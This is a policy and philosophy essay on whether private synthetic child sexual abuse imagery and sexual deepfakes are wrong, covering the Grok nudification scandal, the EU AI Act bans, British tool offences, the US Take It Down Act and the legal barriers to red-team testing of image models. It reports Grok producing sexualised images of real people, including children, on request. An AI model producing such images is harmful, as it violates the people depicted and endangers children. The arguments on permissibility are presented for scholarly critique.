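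In *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?*, John Tillson argues that committing virtual murder is wrong too, and his argument doesn't rely on games damaging players' characters or changing their behaviour. His position is consistent, but it condemns a pastime that many millions of people consider innocent.

*The Gamer's Dilemma*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reports that Christopher Bartel distinguishes the two acts by arguing that virtual child abuse is itself an instance of child pornography, while virtual murder is not. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether the man's image is wrong. The game would be objectionable because it contained synthetic CSAM, and the question is whether synthetic CSAM is wrong when it harms no one.

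Carl Öhman found a similar inconsistency in people's views on deepfakes, which he called the "pervert's dilemma". Most people see nothing wrong with an ordinary sexual fantasy about another adult who hasn't agreed to it, yet they think it wrong to make a sexual deepfake of her without her agreement. Prindle Institute's *Deepfake Porn and the Pervert’s Dilemma* points out that people also use deepfakes to bully and harass, which is clearly wrong. Öhman excludes such uses by imagining a video that the woman can never find out about and its maker can't pass on. Philosophical Disquisitions (2020) explains that he sees no obvious reason why turning a fantasy into a material object should make a moral difference.

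Öhman's dilemma is about adults. It has no exact counterpart for synthetic CSAM, because most people would not call the corresponding fantasy innocent.

Öhman's own solution is to judge deepfakes as a social practice. The security company Deeptrace found in 2019 that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and that 99% of those used women's faces. He argues that the practice helps to degrade women as a group, which private fantasies do not. But he accepts that a single secret deepfake, considered on its own, is no worse than a fantasy. His objection to the practice therefore doesn't extend to the private video, which can hardly help to degrade women as a group if only its maker ever sees it.

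### Using a real person's likeness

A better explanation of what is wrong with the private deepfake would show how it wrongs the woman in it. In *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, Benn (2025) tries to do this without making any claim about how pornography affects its viewers or society.

Benn begins by arguing that a sexual image can wrong the people in it even when the act it shows was acceptable. If a couple have consensual sex in a rented holiday flat and the owner films them with a hidden camera, he wrongs them because they consented to the sex but not to the recording.

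Benn then asks what makes a picture a picture *of* someone, and finds two connections. One is likeness, which lets other people recognise the person. The other is what she calls a material connection, made when a camera records light from the person's body. Likeness may not be enough. In an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, an ant crawling across the sand happens to trace a face like Winston Churchill's, but it hasn't made a picture of Churchill. Likeness isn't necessary either, because a blurred photograph of a woman from the neck down is still a photograph of her, even if she couldn't recognise it.

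A deepfake usually has both connections, since its maker starts with a photograph and keeps the face. Editing the photograph doesn't break them. Victorian studios routinely removed wrinkles and slimmed waists, and the results were still portraits of their customers. Similarly, a man who puts a filter on a secretly taken nude photograph still needed the woman's consent.

Benn still has to show that a person's consent is necessary even when the original photograph was innocent. Benn borrows Michael Rea's account of pornography, in which whether a picture is pornographic depends partly on how its intended audience will probably use it. Rea thought that a nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe would be pornography in *Hustler*, though it wasn't in *Life*. Putting a woman's holiday photo into a sexual video changes its use in the same way, and she didn't agree to that use even if she posted the photo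 for anyone to see.

Benn considers two simpler explanations and rejects both. A deepfake doesn't invade the woman's privacy, because it reveals nothing about her actual private life. It may defame an adult, but defamation can't explain what is wrong with a sexual image of a child, who has done nothing shameful even in the picture. De Ruiter (2021) also supports the woman's complaint, arguing that our image and voice are so closely linked to who we are that protection against realistic manipulation of them should be a fundamental moral right.

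No step in Benn's argument requires anyone to suffer, so it still applies if the image harms no one. People can be wronged without ever finding out. Räsänen (2026), who is sceptical of appeals to consent in this debate, gives the example in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn* of a rape victim who was unconscious and never learns what happened. In Feinberg's terms, the secret deepfake violates a right without setting back an interest, like the broken promise of a lift to the airport.

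The argument is simplest for real children. They can't consent to sexual images of themselves, and although a parent can consent to surgery on a child's behalf, a parent can't consent to these images. So anyone who turns a real child's photograph into a sexual image always wrongs that child.

Someone might challenge this with the view of consent in Moen and Sterri's *Pedophilia and Computer-Generated Child Pornography* (2018). They argue that sexual abuse is wrong because it exposes children to a high risk of serious harm, and that this risk also explains why a child can't consent to it. A ten-year-old can agree to play basketball because basketball is fairly safe. They make this argument only about abuse. If it also applied to pictures, a child's inability to consent wouldn't matter when a picture was harmless. That seems wrong, because the owner of the flat wrongs his adult guests even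 if he never shows anyone the film, and it would be strange if children had a weaker claim to their own likeness than adults do.

Öhman's comparison is a harder problem for Benn's argument. A man who fantasises about a colleague also uses her likeness, and his memory of her face comes from her just as a photograph would. Benn would have to explain why the man doesn't need her consent to fantasise.

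The best answer probably depends on what can be asked of him rather than on what the act does to her. Nobody could live with a duty to get permission for their thoughts, many of which are involuntary, but anyone can refrain from making a video. Freedom of thought is important enough to outweigh any claim she has over his fantasies, but the freedom to make sexual videos of unwilling people is not important enough to outweigh her claim over the video. This justifies treating the two acts differently, though it doesn't show that the video is any worse for her. A harder case, between the two, is a man who draws a recognisable woman from memory and then burns the drawing. On Benn's view he seems to need her consent, but some people would say he was creepy and had done her no wrong.

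Synthetic CSAM has nobody's likeness in it, so nobody has this complaint. The closest complaint would come from children whose ordinary photographs were among the billions a developer used to train an image generator. Benn accepts that the connection between a person and an image can be too weak to matter, and suggests that it might be if a single pixel from someone's photograph supplied the skin colour in a sexual image. Most children's photographs probably contribute less than that to any one synthetic picture.

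### Are sexual deepfakes worse than other deepfakes?

Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, sought €100,000 in damages over sexual deepfakes of her that appeared online. Räsänen asks why we would mind much less if the videos had shown her eating an apple. She wouldn't have consented to those either, so lack of consent can't fully explain why the sexual ones seem worse, and something about sex must also matter.

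Räsänen argues that this is awkward for anyone who also approves of OnlyFans, a website where people sell videos of themselves, many of them sexual. Its defenders often say that sex is no big deal, but then it's hard to see why a sexual deepfake should be so much worse than one about an apple. If sex *is* a big deal, because it ought to be a private expression of love, then selling it to strangers looks wrong too. Räsänen adapted the argument from David Benatar, who claimed in 2002 that people who see nothing wrong with casual sex can't explain why rape is worse than other assaults.

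Reputation can't explain why a private sexual deepfake would be worse than a private apple video, because nobody else sees it. Sexual deepfakes that are shared do ruin reputations, unlike apple videos, but Räsänen thinks that if there's nothing wrong with having sex on camera, the fault lies with the people who shame the victim. He compares them to the racists in an imaginary society where a fake video of a man merely talking to someone of another race would disgrace him.

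Another philosopher, Fiona Woollard, replied to Benatar that sexual autonomy is more important than other kinds of autonomy. Räsänen asks why it would be, unless sex is special in a way that also counts against OnlyFans. But he seems to assume that sex can be special only if it belongs in private between people who love each other. Sex could instead be special, as religion is, because it is so important that each person should decide about it for herself. A woman may preach her faith to millions, but a fake video of her renouncing it would still be much worse than a fake video of her eating an apple. We don't think her preaching shows that faith is trivial, or that the seriousness of the fake means she should worship at home.

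Räsänen could object that the fake renunciation is bad only because its subject takes religion seriously, so a sexual deepfake would wrong a porn actor less than a prime minister. He rightly finds that conclusion hard to believe. But a person's claim to decide doesn't weaken each time she consents. The porn actor chose which videos to make, and the deepfake takes that choice away from her.

Even if Räsänen is right, he has shown only that some people must change one of their views, and he says he isn't defending deepfakes. His examples are also videos of adults that somebody shared. The puzzle hardly arises for real children, because defenders of OnlyFans don't think children should be on it. Synthetic CSAM involves no real person, so there is no consent to compare.

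### Taking pleasure in abuse

If a picture wrongs nobody it depicts, perhaps the wrong lies in enjoying it. Neil Levy argued in 2002 that synthetic CSAM is objectionable because it eroticises inequality. Unlike two adults, an adult and a child can never have sex as equals, so this material necessarily presents inequality as sexually attractive. Levy thought this set back women's efforts to achieve sexual equality. Stephanie Patridge objected that this explains the wrong only indirectly, since people horrified by such material are thinking of children, not women.

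A defender of Levy could reply that children also suffer from a culture that sexualises them. But an image that one man looks at alone can't change the culture, so neither version of the argument applies to it. Levy would instead have to say that taking sexual pleasure in somebody's subordination is wrong in itself, even in fiction. That would condemn many adults who act out unequal roles with a willing partner. He could answer that these adults really are equals and can stop whenever they like, unlike the people involved in making an image of child abuse, but this contrast assumes that real people were involved, which isn't true of a synthetic image.

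Other philosophers focus on character. John Danaher, writing about robots that look like children, argued that people who enjoy simulating child abuse either want to commit the real thing or show "a socially problematic form of moral sensitivity". This suggests a solution to Luck's dilemma. A typical player shoots virtual soldiers to win, not because he would like to kill someone, whereas a man who seeks out synthetic CSAM usually does so because what it represents excites him. A player who loved virtual murder because he longed to kill people would be just as alarming, so on this view the moral difference lies in the usual motives.

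Moen and Sterri grant, for the sake of argument, that bad character can make a practice wrong. They deny that Danaher's criticism applies to most paedophiles, who did not choose their attraction and can't redirect it to adults. In their view, a paedophile who would prefer a real child but uses material that involves none is showing concern for children. They add that paedophiles mostly describe a longing for affection and intimacy, not a wish to do harm. They conclude that it can be morally permissible for such a person to use computer-generated material. If we found out that an acquaintance did so, we would have good reason to worry about the attraction it revealed, but not about the use itself.

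They also believed that access to such material probably reduces abuse, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. But their reply to Danaher doesn't depend on that belief, and they are right that nobody deserves blame for the attraction itself.

It is less convincing about the use of these images. Looking at a synthetic image is better than abusing a child, but a man who does neither shows at least as much concern for children, and he may be able to get treatment. Paedophiles' accounts of their own motives are also weak evidence, because they have a strong reason to describe themselves kindly. Even a man who sincerely thinks his desires are affectionate is enjoying the idea of something that would gravely harm a child, and if he doesn't want that harm, he is at least ignoring it.

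Moen and Sterri might answer that everyone ignores harm when enjoying fiction, because crime novels would otherwise be unbearable. But most readers of crime novels don't want to commit the crimes, whereas the man with the image probably wants what it represents, even if he never acts on the desire.

The argument from character may prove less than its supporters want. On Scanlon's account, a person's attitudes usually affect what his act means and how far we may blame him, rather than whether the act is permissible. A friend who found out about the image could reasonably end the friendship and keep her children away from him. To show that he had also done wrong, she would have to show that he had a duty not to take pleasure in representations of grave evils, and it isn't clear to whom he would owe it. Many people would accept such a duty and say that a man who spent his evenings gloating over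 an imaginary massacre was doing wrong, even if nobody ever knew. Others think that every duty is owed to somebody, and they would find him contemptible but not think he had done wrong.

### Is the intuition evidence?

Many people will remain certain that the image is wrong even if they find all these arguments weak. Philosophers often count such certainty as evidence that it is wrong. *Framing the Gamer's Dilemma* (Hemmingsen, 2024) contrasts this with a psychologist's approach, which is to explain moral intuitions whether or not they are correct.

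In the best-known psychological study of such certainty, from 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 30 University of Virginia students about stories designed to be offensive but harmless. In one, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. In another, a woman who works in a laboratory eats a piece of a donated corpse that is about to be cremated. Only 20% of the students thought the siblings' act was acceptable, and only 13% thought the woman's was.

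The interviewer then argued with them. If a student worried about an unhealthy baby, for example, the interviewer pointed out that the siblings had used contraception. Students often gave up one reason after another but still judged the act wrong, and some said they just knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why. Haidt and his colleagues called this **moral dumbfounding**. Haidt later used it to argue that people usually reach moral judgements by quick intuition and find their reasons afterwards. If he is right, people who condemn the private image may not have a reason.

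Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman re-examined the siblings' case in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015) and found that participants tended not to believe the act was harmless, despite what the story stated. A person who expects incest to damage a family has a good reason to condemn it, even if an interviewer tells her to ignore that reason. Other participants thought incest was wrong simply because it broke an important moral rule. After allowing for both reasons, the researchers judged only one of 53 participants in one of their studies to be truly dumbfounded.

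In 2020 Cillian McHugh and colleagues objected that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire doesn't show that the reason produced the judgement. When they discounted only the participants who had also mentioned the reason themselves, they found dumbfounding again. Their objection is about how many people are dumbfounded, though, and doesn't remove the problem that people who are told to suppose an act harmless may not believe it.

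That matters here because it is reasonable, on the present evidence, to doubt that synthetic CSAM is harmless. A woman who hears about the man and his image may be reacting to the risk that such men pose in real life, which she was told to ignore. If so, her reaction is evidence about images that exist, but not about the imaginary one.

*An empirical investigation of the Gamer's Dilemma* (Formosa, Montefiore and colleagues, 2024) also tested whether people have the intuitions Luck described. Participants were asked to imagine games in which they committed virtual murder or molestation, against an adult or a child, with high or low realism. Hemmingsen reports that they found both acts unacceptable, and molestation more so. Luck's claim that virtual murder is permissible therefore has less support than he supposed, since participants' judgments of the two acts differed only in degree.

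Whether the victim was an adult or a child made no significant difference in most versions of the scenario. This counts against treating the intuition as evidence of a wrong specific to synthetic CSAM, because people seem to be reacting to sexual violence in general.

*Extending the Gamer's Dilemma* (Montefiore, Formosa and Polito, 2024) found the same preference outside video games. The study gave each of 682 US adults one scenario in which a fictional character murders or sexually assaults an adult stranger. Participants rated how morally acceptable it was to watch the act, read about it or make it happen, from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable).

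| What the researchers compared | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Murder | 4.14 |
| Sexual assault | 2.90 |
| Films and novels, where the audience has no control | 4.30 |
| Video games and choose-your-own-adventure books, where it does | 2.74 |

Control mattered even more than the kind of act: participants judged an act much more harshly when they had to make the character do it than when they only watched or read about it. If people judge private images in the same way, they would presumably condemn making one more than keeping one. This is a guess, because the study covered neither private images nor child victims. US law currently also treats making one as worse than keeping one, though the courts reached that position for different reasons.

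Montefiore and colleagues also asked participants to explain their ratings, and suspected some dumbfounding among those who disapproved. In about a quarter of the negative comments, participants said little more than that the act was immoral or disgusting. Others objected to enjoying or endorsing the act, or feared that the story would make the real crime seem normal. These are versions of the arguments from character and from harm, so many of those who disapproved had reasons, though the stipulation excludes some of those reasons.

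Psychology may also explain why virtual murder and virtual child abuse seem so different. *Splintering the gamer's dilemma*, by Jens Kjeldgaard-Christiansen, argues that the words "murder" and "paedophilia" lead people to expect very different typical cases, and that these expectations bias their judgements. People can easily imagine killing in a game for strategy or revenge, but they assume that anyone who chooses virtual child abuse desires the real act. Tillson suggests that a taboo exaggerates our reaction to virtual child abuse, and that years of simulated violence have dulled our reaction to virtual murder. If violent games have had that effect, that is a reason for players to trust their tolerance of virtual murder less, rather than their horror at virtual child abuse.

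Explaining why people have an intuition doesn't prove it false. Humans may have evolved to fear snakes, and some snakes are still dangerous. An explanation undermines an intuition only if it shows that people would have the intuition whether or not it was correct. People would probably feel horror at the private image even if the only thing wrong with such images were the danger to real children. Their horror is therefore a good reason to look for an argument that the private image is wrong, but weak evidence on its own.

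### Which arguments survive

Once we suppose that the image affects no one, the arguments give different answers for different people in the picture:

| Argument | Image of a real adult | Image of a real child | Synthetic CSAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Consent** | Wrong if she did not agree | Always wrong | Does not apply |
| **Inequality** | Fails, because nobody else sees it | Fails, because nobody else sees it | Fails, unless the pleasure is wrong in itself |
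| **Character** | May add to the blame | May add to the blame | Supports blame, but may not show a wrong |

The image wrongs a particular person only according to the argument from consent, so that argument also affects whether the image's owner has a moral right to be left alone. Under Galston's limit, a man who secretly makes a sexual deepfake of his neighbour or her child has no such right, because he violates the rights of the person depicted. The limit doesn't remove that right from a man whose image depicts no real person and harms nobody.

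Legal moralists will then find it hard to identify the wrong they need in the imaginary case. They can say that the man takes pleasure in something vile, and they may be right that he shouldn't, but this is a wrong of thought and feeling, the kind liberals least want the state to punish. Anyone who believes that keeping synthetic CSAM is a grave wrong, and not just a shameful habit, can argue more strongly by rejecting the stipulation that it harms no one. In practice, nobody who keeps such an image can be sure that it will stay private or leave him unchanged, and if he is mistaken, a child may suffer.

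## Banning the tool instead of punishing the thought

A man who keeps a synthetic image at home can argue that what he looks at in private is his own business. That defense doesn't cover a company that sells software for making such images, because selling a product isn't a private act. A state that hesitates to punish the man could therefore ban the software instead.

Mill would have accepted part of this argument. In *On Liberty* he called trade "a social act", meaning that anyone who sells to the public affects other people and must answer to society for it. US obscenity law makes a similar distinction, since *Stanley* protects keeping an obscene film at home but not selling one.

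Banning the tool also avoids most of the home searches that liberals fear, because a regulator can often catch a supplier just by reading its adverts and testing its product. One order against a supplier may affect thousands of users, so officials needn't choose which of them to suspect.

The state still needs a reason for the ban. With deepfakes, the people depicted have a claim to decide how others use their likeness, and the supplier helps users violate it. Synthetic CSAM depicts no real person, so the reason has to be either a risk to children or the immorality of the material. The evidence of risk is weak, but a ban on sales requires less evidence than a prison sentence does.

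### What users lose

Mill also noticed the argument's weakness. He considered laws that restricted the sale of poisons, banned alcohol or kept opium out of China, and objected to them as infringements on the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. If nobody may supply a tool, permission to use it at home is worth little to people who can't build it.

The US Supreme Court faced this problem with contraceptives. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), it struck down a ban on using them and criticized Connecticut for forbidding their use instead of regulating their manufacture or sale. In *Carey v. Population Services International* (1977), it also struck down restrictions on selling them, because people who can't get contraceptives can't freely decide whether to have children. Although the Court has protected people's right to have obscene films at home, it never extended that right to selling them.

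The Court treated these cases differently because it had different reasons for protecting the private act. It thought decisions about having children were valuable in themselves. It never thought this about watching obscene films, and protected Robert Stanley mainly to keep the state out of people's homes and minds.

A state can ban a tool without hypocrisy while tolerating its private use, if it tolerates that use only because it distrusts its own power to police thought. But if the use itself deserves protection, banning the tool is hypocritical. A government that let people read any novel at home but closed every printing press would not be respecting their freedom to read. Hardly anyone thinks the private use of synthetic CSAM deserves such protection.

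The uncertainty about substitution also applies to a ban on tools. If synthetic images keep some men from abusing children, banning the software could lead to more abuse, just as punishing possession could.

### Tools with many uses

Most software that can produce illegal images is used mainly to produce legal ones. Nobody holds pencil manufacturers responsible for what people draw, and a law that did so would put them out of business.

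Copyright lawyers argued over a similar problem with video recorders. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the Supreme Court let Sony keep selling recorders that customers could use to copy films illegally, because the machines also had substantial lawful uses. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), it held that a company that promotes its product for illegal copying is liable even if the product has lawful uses. Similar rules for AI would make a company liable for advertising a nudification app, but not for releasing a general image generator without trying to prevent obvious misuse.

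We have good reason to ask more of an AI company than of Sony. When somebody uses an image generator through a website, the company's own computers produce each picture, so the company can build in checks before delivering it. The comparison with pencils works better once people have downloaded the software, because the company can no longer see or control what they do with it.

### The Grok scandal

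Nudification tools had been around for years, mostly as obscure apps and websites. At the end of December 2025, large numbers of people on the social network X began using Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real people into sexual images. Grok posted the results publicly on X.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the images were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The estimate for children is rougher because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample. The 3 million figure includes adults in underwear or swimwear, so the number of nude images must have been much smaller.

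Regulators responded within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026, California's attorney general opened one on 14 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. X first limited image editing to paying subscribers and then announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

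Ofcom and the Commission were relying on laws about how platforms handle illegal content, not on a ban on supplying the tool. British ministers had already promised such a ban in December 2025. After the scandal, they hurried to use a law that Parliament had passed the previous June. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*, the new offences came into force on 6 February 2026. They include creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent and asking someone else to create one.

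The scandal broke while EU lawmakers were working on a bill to simplify the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not mention nudification tools or child sexual abuse material, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments added bans on both.

### The EU's two bans

The bill became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which adds two items to the AI Act's list of forbidden practices. Both have applied since 2 December 2026:

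- The first ban concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent.
- The second ban concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate CSAM. It uses the definition in a 2011 EU directive on child sexual abuse, which covers realistic images of children who don't exist.

Both bans apply to supplying a system and to using one. A provider may not put a system on the EU market, or into service there, if its intended purpose is to produce the banned material. The same applies if the system's design or features make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Users break the ban only if they use the system for the purpose of producing such material.

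Consent matters only to the first ban. A company may offer a tool for making intimate images of adults if it has a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the people shown. The first ban also doesn't cover cartoonish pictures, images of nobody identifiable, or realistic pictures that reveal no intimate parts, so it would miss many of the Grok images, such as those that put women in swimwear. Merely brightening an existing intimate photograph or changing its background doesn't count as manipulating it.

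The first ban doesn't cover sexual images of adults who don't exist, because nobody's consent is missing. Yet the second ban covers realistic sexual images of children who don't exist, which the argument from consent can't explain.

The lawmakers gave their reasons in the recitals, the numbered explanations that open an EU law. They describe non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence, particularly against women, that threatens victims' dignity, autonomy and private life. They consider CSAM, including fully synthetic material, a grave threat to children, and argue that systems which generate it "risk normalising, amplifying and perpetuating sexual violence against children".

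The recitals cite no evidence for normalisation, which the judges in *Anderegg* found unproven. The lawmakers also appeal to human dignity. A deepfake can insult the dignity of the woman in it, but an image that depicts no real child can insult human dignity only by degrading children in general. That argument is close to saying that the image is immoral in itself.

The lawmakers accept that both bans restrict free expression and the freedom to run a business, but call the restrictions "closely tailored". Most of their examples concern images of adults. The CSAM ban is narrowed mainly by the rule on safeguards, which lets companies keep selling general software if they take reasonable steps to prevent this use. The recitals also state that providers may keep developing the technical capability to generate images.

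#### The private user

The ban on use applies only to a "deployer", which the AI Act defines to exclude anyone who uses a system in a personal, non-professional activity. A man who makes images at home for himself therefore doesn't appear to break the EU ban, though the company that supplied the system may.

Whether the user is punished depends on national criminal law. The 2011 directive generally requires EU countries to criminalise producing and possessing CSAM, but it lets them exempt realistic images that a person makes and keeps solely for private use, if no sexual images of real children were used to make them and there is no risk of them spreading. The condition about real children may be hard to meet if the system's developer trained it on abuse imagery. Where the conditions are met, a country may leave private use unpunished while the EU bans the tool, as the argument about products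 recommends.

### A general image generator under the EU rules

Suppose a small company offers an image generator to advertisers in the EU through a website. The company has never promoted the generator for sexual images.

A regulator would start with the generator's intended purpose. Under the AI Act, this depends on what the provider says in its instructions, adverts and technical documents. The company describes the generator in its documents as an advertising tool, so making banned material is not its intended purpose. If the company advertised it as a way to undress anyone in a photograph, that purpose alone would make the product illegal.

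The regulator would then ask whether banned material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome. After Grok, a company can hardly say it didn't foresee such misuse. The outcome is reproducible if ordinary users can get banned material repeatedly, but probably not if one such image appeared once and nobody could get another. The regulation sets no number of attempts, so regulators and courts will have to decide how often is enough.

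If the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible, the case depends on the safeguards. The recitals suggest several the company could combine, including cleaning its training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output, and letting people report abuse. The safeguards must be reasonable for that system, match the state of the art, and account for foreseeable attempts to get round them.

The regulation is less clear about how well the safeguards must work. The binding text requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, but the recitals also accept safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Courts use recitals to interpret EU law, so the company probably doesn't have to guarantee that the generator will never fail. It does have to correct misuse that it observes or others report, so a company that released a well-protected product could still break the law later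 by ignoring complaints.

Suppose the company also releases a version for people to download. It can't monitor how they use it, and the recitals say that corrective measures should take account of how a provider released its system, including as open source. Somebody who substantially alters a copy so that it produces CSAM, and supplies the result to others, would be responsible for the altered system. But the regulation doesn't define "significant technical modification", and companies will argue about how much work counts as significant. A company that releases only the model, without an interface or anything else a user needs, may also argue that it hasn't supplied an "AI system".

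| What happens | Likely result under the EU bans |
| --- | --- |
| The company promotes the generator for undressing people without their consent | It may not supply the generator |
| Ordinary users can repeatedly get banned material, and the safeguards are poor | It may not supply the generator |
| The safeguards match the state of the art, and the company corrects failures | It may supply the generator |
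| Somebody substantially alters a downloaded copy to produce CSAM and offers it in the EU | He may not supply the altered version, but the company may still supply the original |
| An advertising agency deliberately makes banned material | The agency breaks the ban, however good the safeguards are |
| The agency gets banned material by accident | The agency does not break the ban |

A company that breaks either ban risks the AI Act's largest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce most of these rules, but the European Commission is responsible for systems built into very large platforms, as Grok is on X.

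These rules deal with general-purpose software better than a rule based only on purpose. A company can't excuse a foreseeable failure by pointing to the lawful pictures its customers make, but it doesn't have to withdraw the product if it can fix the failure. However, the rules create uncertainty, especially for small companies that can't afford to match the best safeguards in the industry. If these companies block more than the law requires as a precaution, users may lose some lawful images, such as medical illustrations.

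### British offences on tools

English law already punishes people for possessing synthetic CSAM, so the British offences on tools add to the punishment of private users instead of replacing it. Paul Gullon-Scott, a British specialist in forensic mental health, contrasts English law with *Anderegg* in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (2026), observing that the American constitutional protection has no real counterpart in the UK.

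One of them, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, has been in force since 29 June 2026. It criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool for creating fake intimate images of adults. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the tool was for that use, so a supplier can't avoid liability by calling an obvious nudification app a photo editor. Suppliers have a defence if they prove they took all reasonable steps to stop people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. The maximum sentence is three years.

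Section 99 doesn't punish people just for having such a tool. They commit a crime only when they use it on a picture of an adult who hasn't consented, or share the result. In October, the Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), guidance for the police on the new offence.

The Act's offence on tools for making CSAM, in section 72, goes further because it also covers mere possession. It applies to anything made or adapted for creating CSAM and carries a maximum sentence of five years. Ministers had not brought it into force by 25 August 2026, and it is unclear whether they have done so since.

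In England, the offence would cover software for making drawings as well as realistic images. Oddly, a court could then give somebody up to five years in prison for possessing the software but no more than three for possessing the drawings. A defender of the law could reply that software can produce any number of drawings and that people can pass it on. But that is a better reason to punish suppliers than to punish a man who keeps the software to himself.

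The government has a better argument about real victims. Its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found a webpage linking to AI models that could reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse. Offenders sell such models for large profits. A model that reproduces a victim's likeness wrongs her in a way that a model producing only imaginary children doesn't, and the argument from consent fully supports banning models that reproduce real victims.

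The government also promises in the factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". Section 72 has no general exemption for developers, but a general image generator isn't something that its developer made *for* creating CSAM. Because the wording is so narrow, the offence wouldn't catch a developer who was merely careless, though the EU's rule on safeguards would.

### The American law on publication

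In the US, the main federal response has been the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, before the Grok scandal. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, or to threaten to do so. It covers realistic AI-made images as well as photographs. The maximum sentence for publishing is two years for an image of an adult and three for an image of a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, enforces this duty.

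Britain has copied the deadline. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reports that platforms in the UK must remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report. The article gives Grok as an example of the chatbots that the British Act now covers.

The American approach leaves private use alone much more clearly than the British one does. A man who makes a deepfake and shows it to nobody doesn't break the Take It Down Act, and neither does the company that sold him the software. The Act therefore doesn't help the woman he has wronged, and even if he publishes the deepfake, it can help her only after people may have seen it.

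The Act doesn't cover synthetic CSAM, because it depicts no identifiable person. A broad American ban on tools for making it would also face constitutional objections, since *Free Speech Coalition* protects such images unless they are obscene. A narrower ban on selling tools intended for obscene images would be more likely to survive a challenge, because the government may already ban sales of the images. Courts would still have to decide whether the tools deserve more protection than the images.

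| Law | Whom it targets | Synthetic CSAM | Maximum penalty | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU bans | Providers, and people who use AI outside private life | Covered if realistic | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Since 2 December 2026 |
| British offence on CSAM tools | Makers, suppliers and possessors | Covered | 5 years in prison | Not in force on 25 August 2026 |
| British offence on nudification tools | Makers and suppliers | Not covered | 3 years in prison | Since 29 June 2026 |
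| US Take It Down Act | People who publish images, and platforms | Not covered | 2 years in prison, or 3 if the image shows a child | Crimes since May 2025, removal duty since May 2026 |

The EU is also revising the 2011 directive, which sets out what member states must treat as a crime. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, an international network of hotlines for reporting abuse imagery, reports that the Parliament and the member states' governments provisionally agreed on the revision in June. The revised directive would cover AI-generated CSAM, deepfakes, and AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce CSAM. On 2 December it still needed formal adoption. Once it is adopted, each country will have to write it into national law.

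Until then, an EU country may have no specific crime of supplying such a system, although the AI Act already lets regulators fine the supplier. Under the recitals to the AI Act bans, prosecutors can act as well as regulators where the two kinds of law overlap, but nobody should receive two criminal punishments for the same conduct.

### When testing a model is a crime

Laws against CSAM can also forbid something that is morally right. The most direct way for a developer to find out whether her model can produce such material is to try. If she succeeds in England, she has made an illegal image, a crime with a maximum sentence of ten years. CARE, a Christian campaign group, complains in *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) that this risk stopped developers from running safety tests at all.

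Developers have some lawful alternatives, such as comparing their training data with lists of known abuse images and removing any matches. But indirect checks can't fully show how a finished model behaves, and the EU expects safeguards that "demonstrably" work. Without a legal way to test, a company might have to choose between breaking the criminal law and selling a product whose safeguards it has never properly checked.

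In a *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), the British Home Office minister David Hanson proposed allowing tests of AI models for child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. Ministers could authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to carry out the tests, according to the government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

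The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create defences for authorised testers through regulations. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, charge fees, and make breaking a condition a crime punishable with a fine. Some strictness is sensible, because otherwise anyone could claim to be testing a model when the police found images on their computer. Ministers have had this power since 29 June 2026, but testers are protected only once ministers have made the regulations and authorised them.

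The EU lets national law determine exceptions to its ban on AI systems that produce CSAM. The ban doesn't apply where someone has a "without right" defence, which means that a country's law excuses their conduct. The recitals give police investigations and testing for compliance with the ban as examples. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) explains that the term allows member states to provide a defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes.

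But member states don't have to provide a defence. If a member state's criminal law has no suitable one, the exception in the AI Act doesn't protect a tester there, even though the EU wants her employer to show that its safeguards work. A company that sells one product across the EU may therefore have to do its testing in countries that permit it.

Authorisation suits large developers and established charities better than independent researchers, who often find faults that companies miss or prefer not to publicise. An unauthorised researcher in Britain who suspects that a popular model can produce CSAM can report her suspicion to the developer or the police. If she confirms it herself by generating an image, she risks prosecution for making that image.

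## What AI companies should refuse when the law does not

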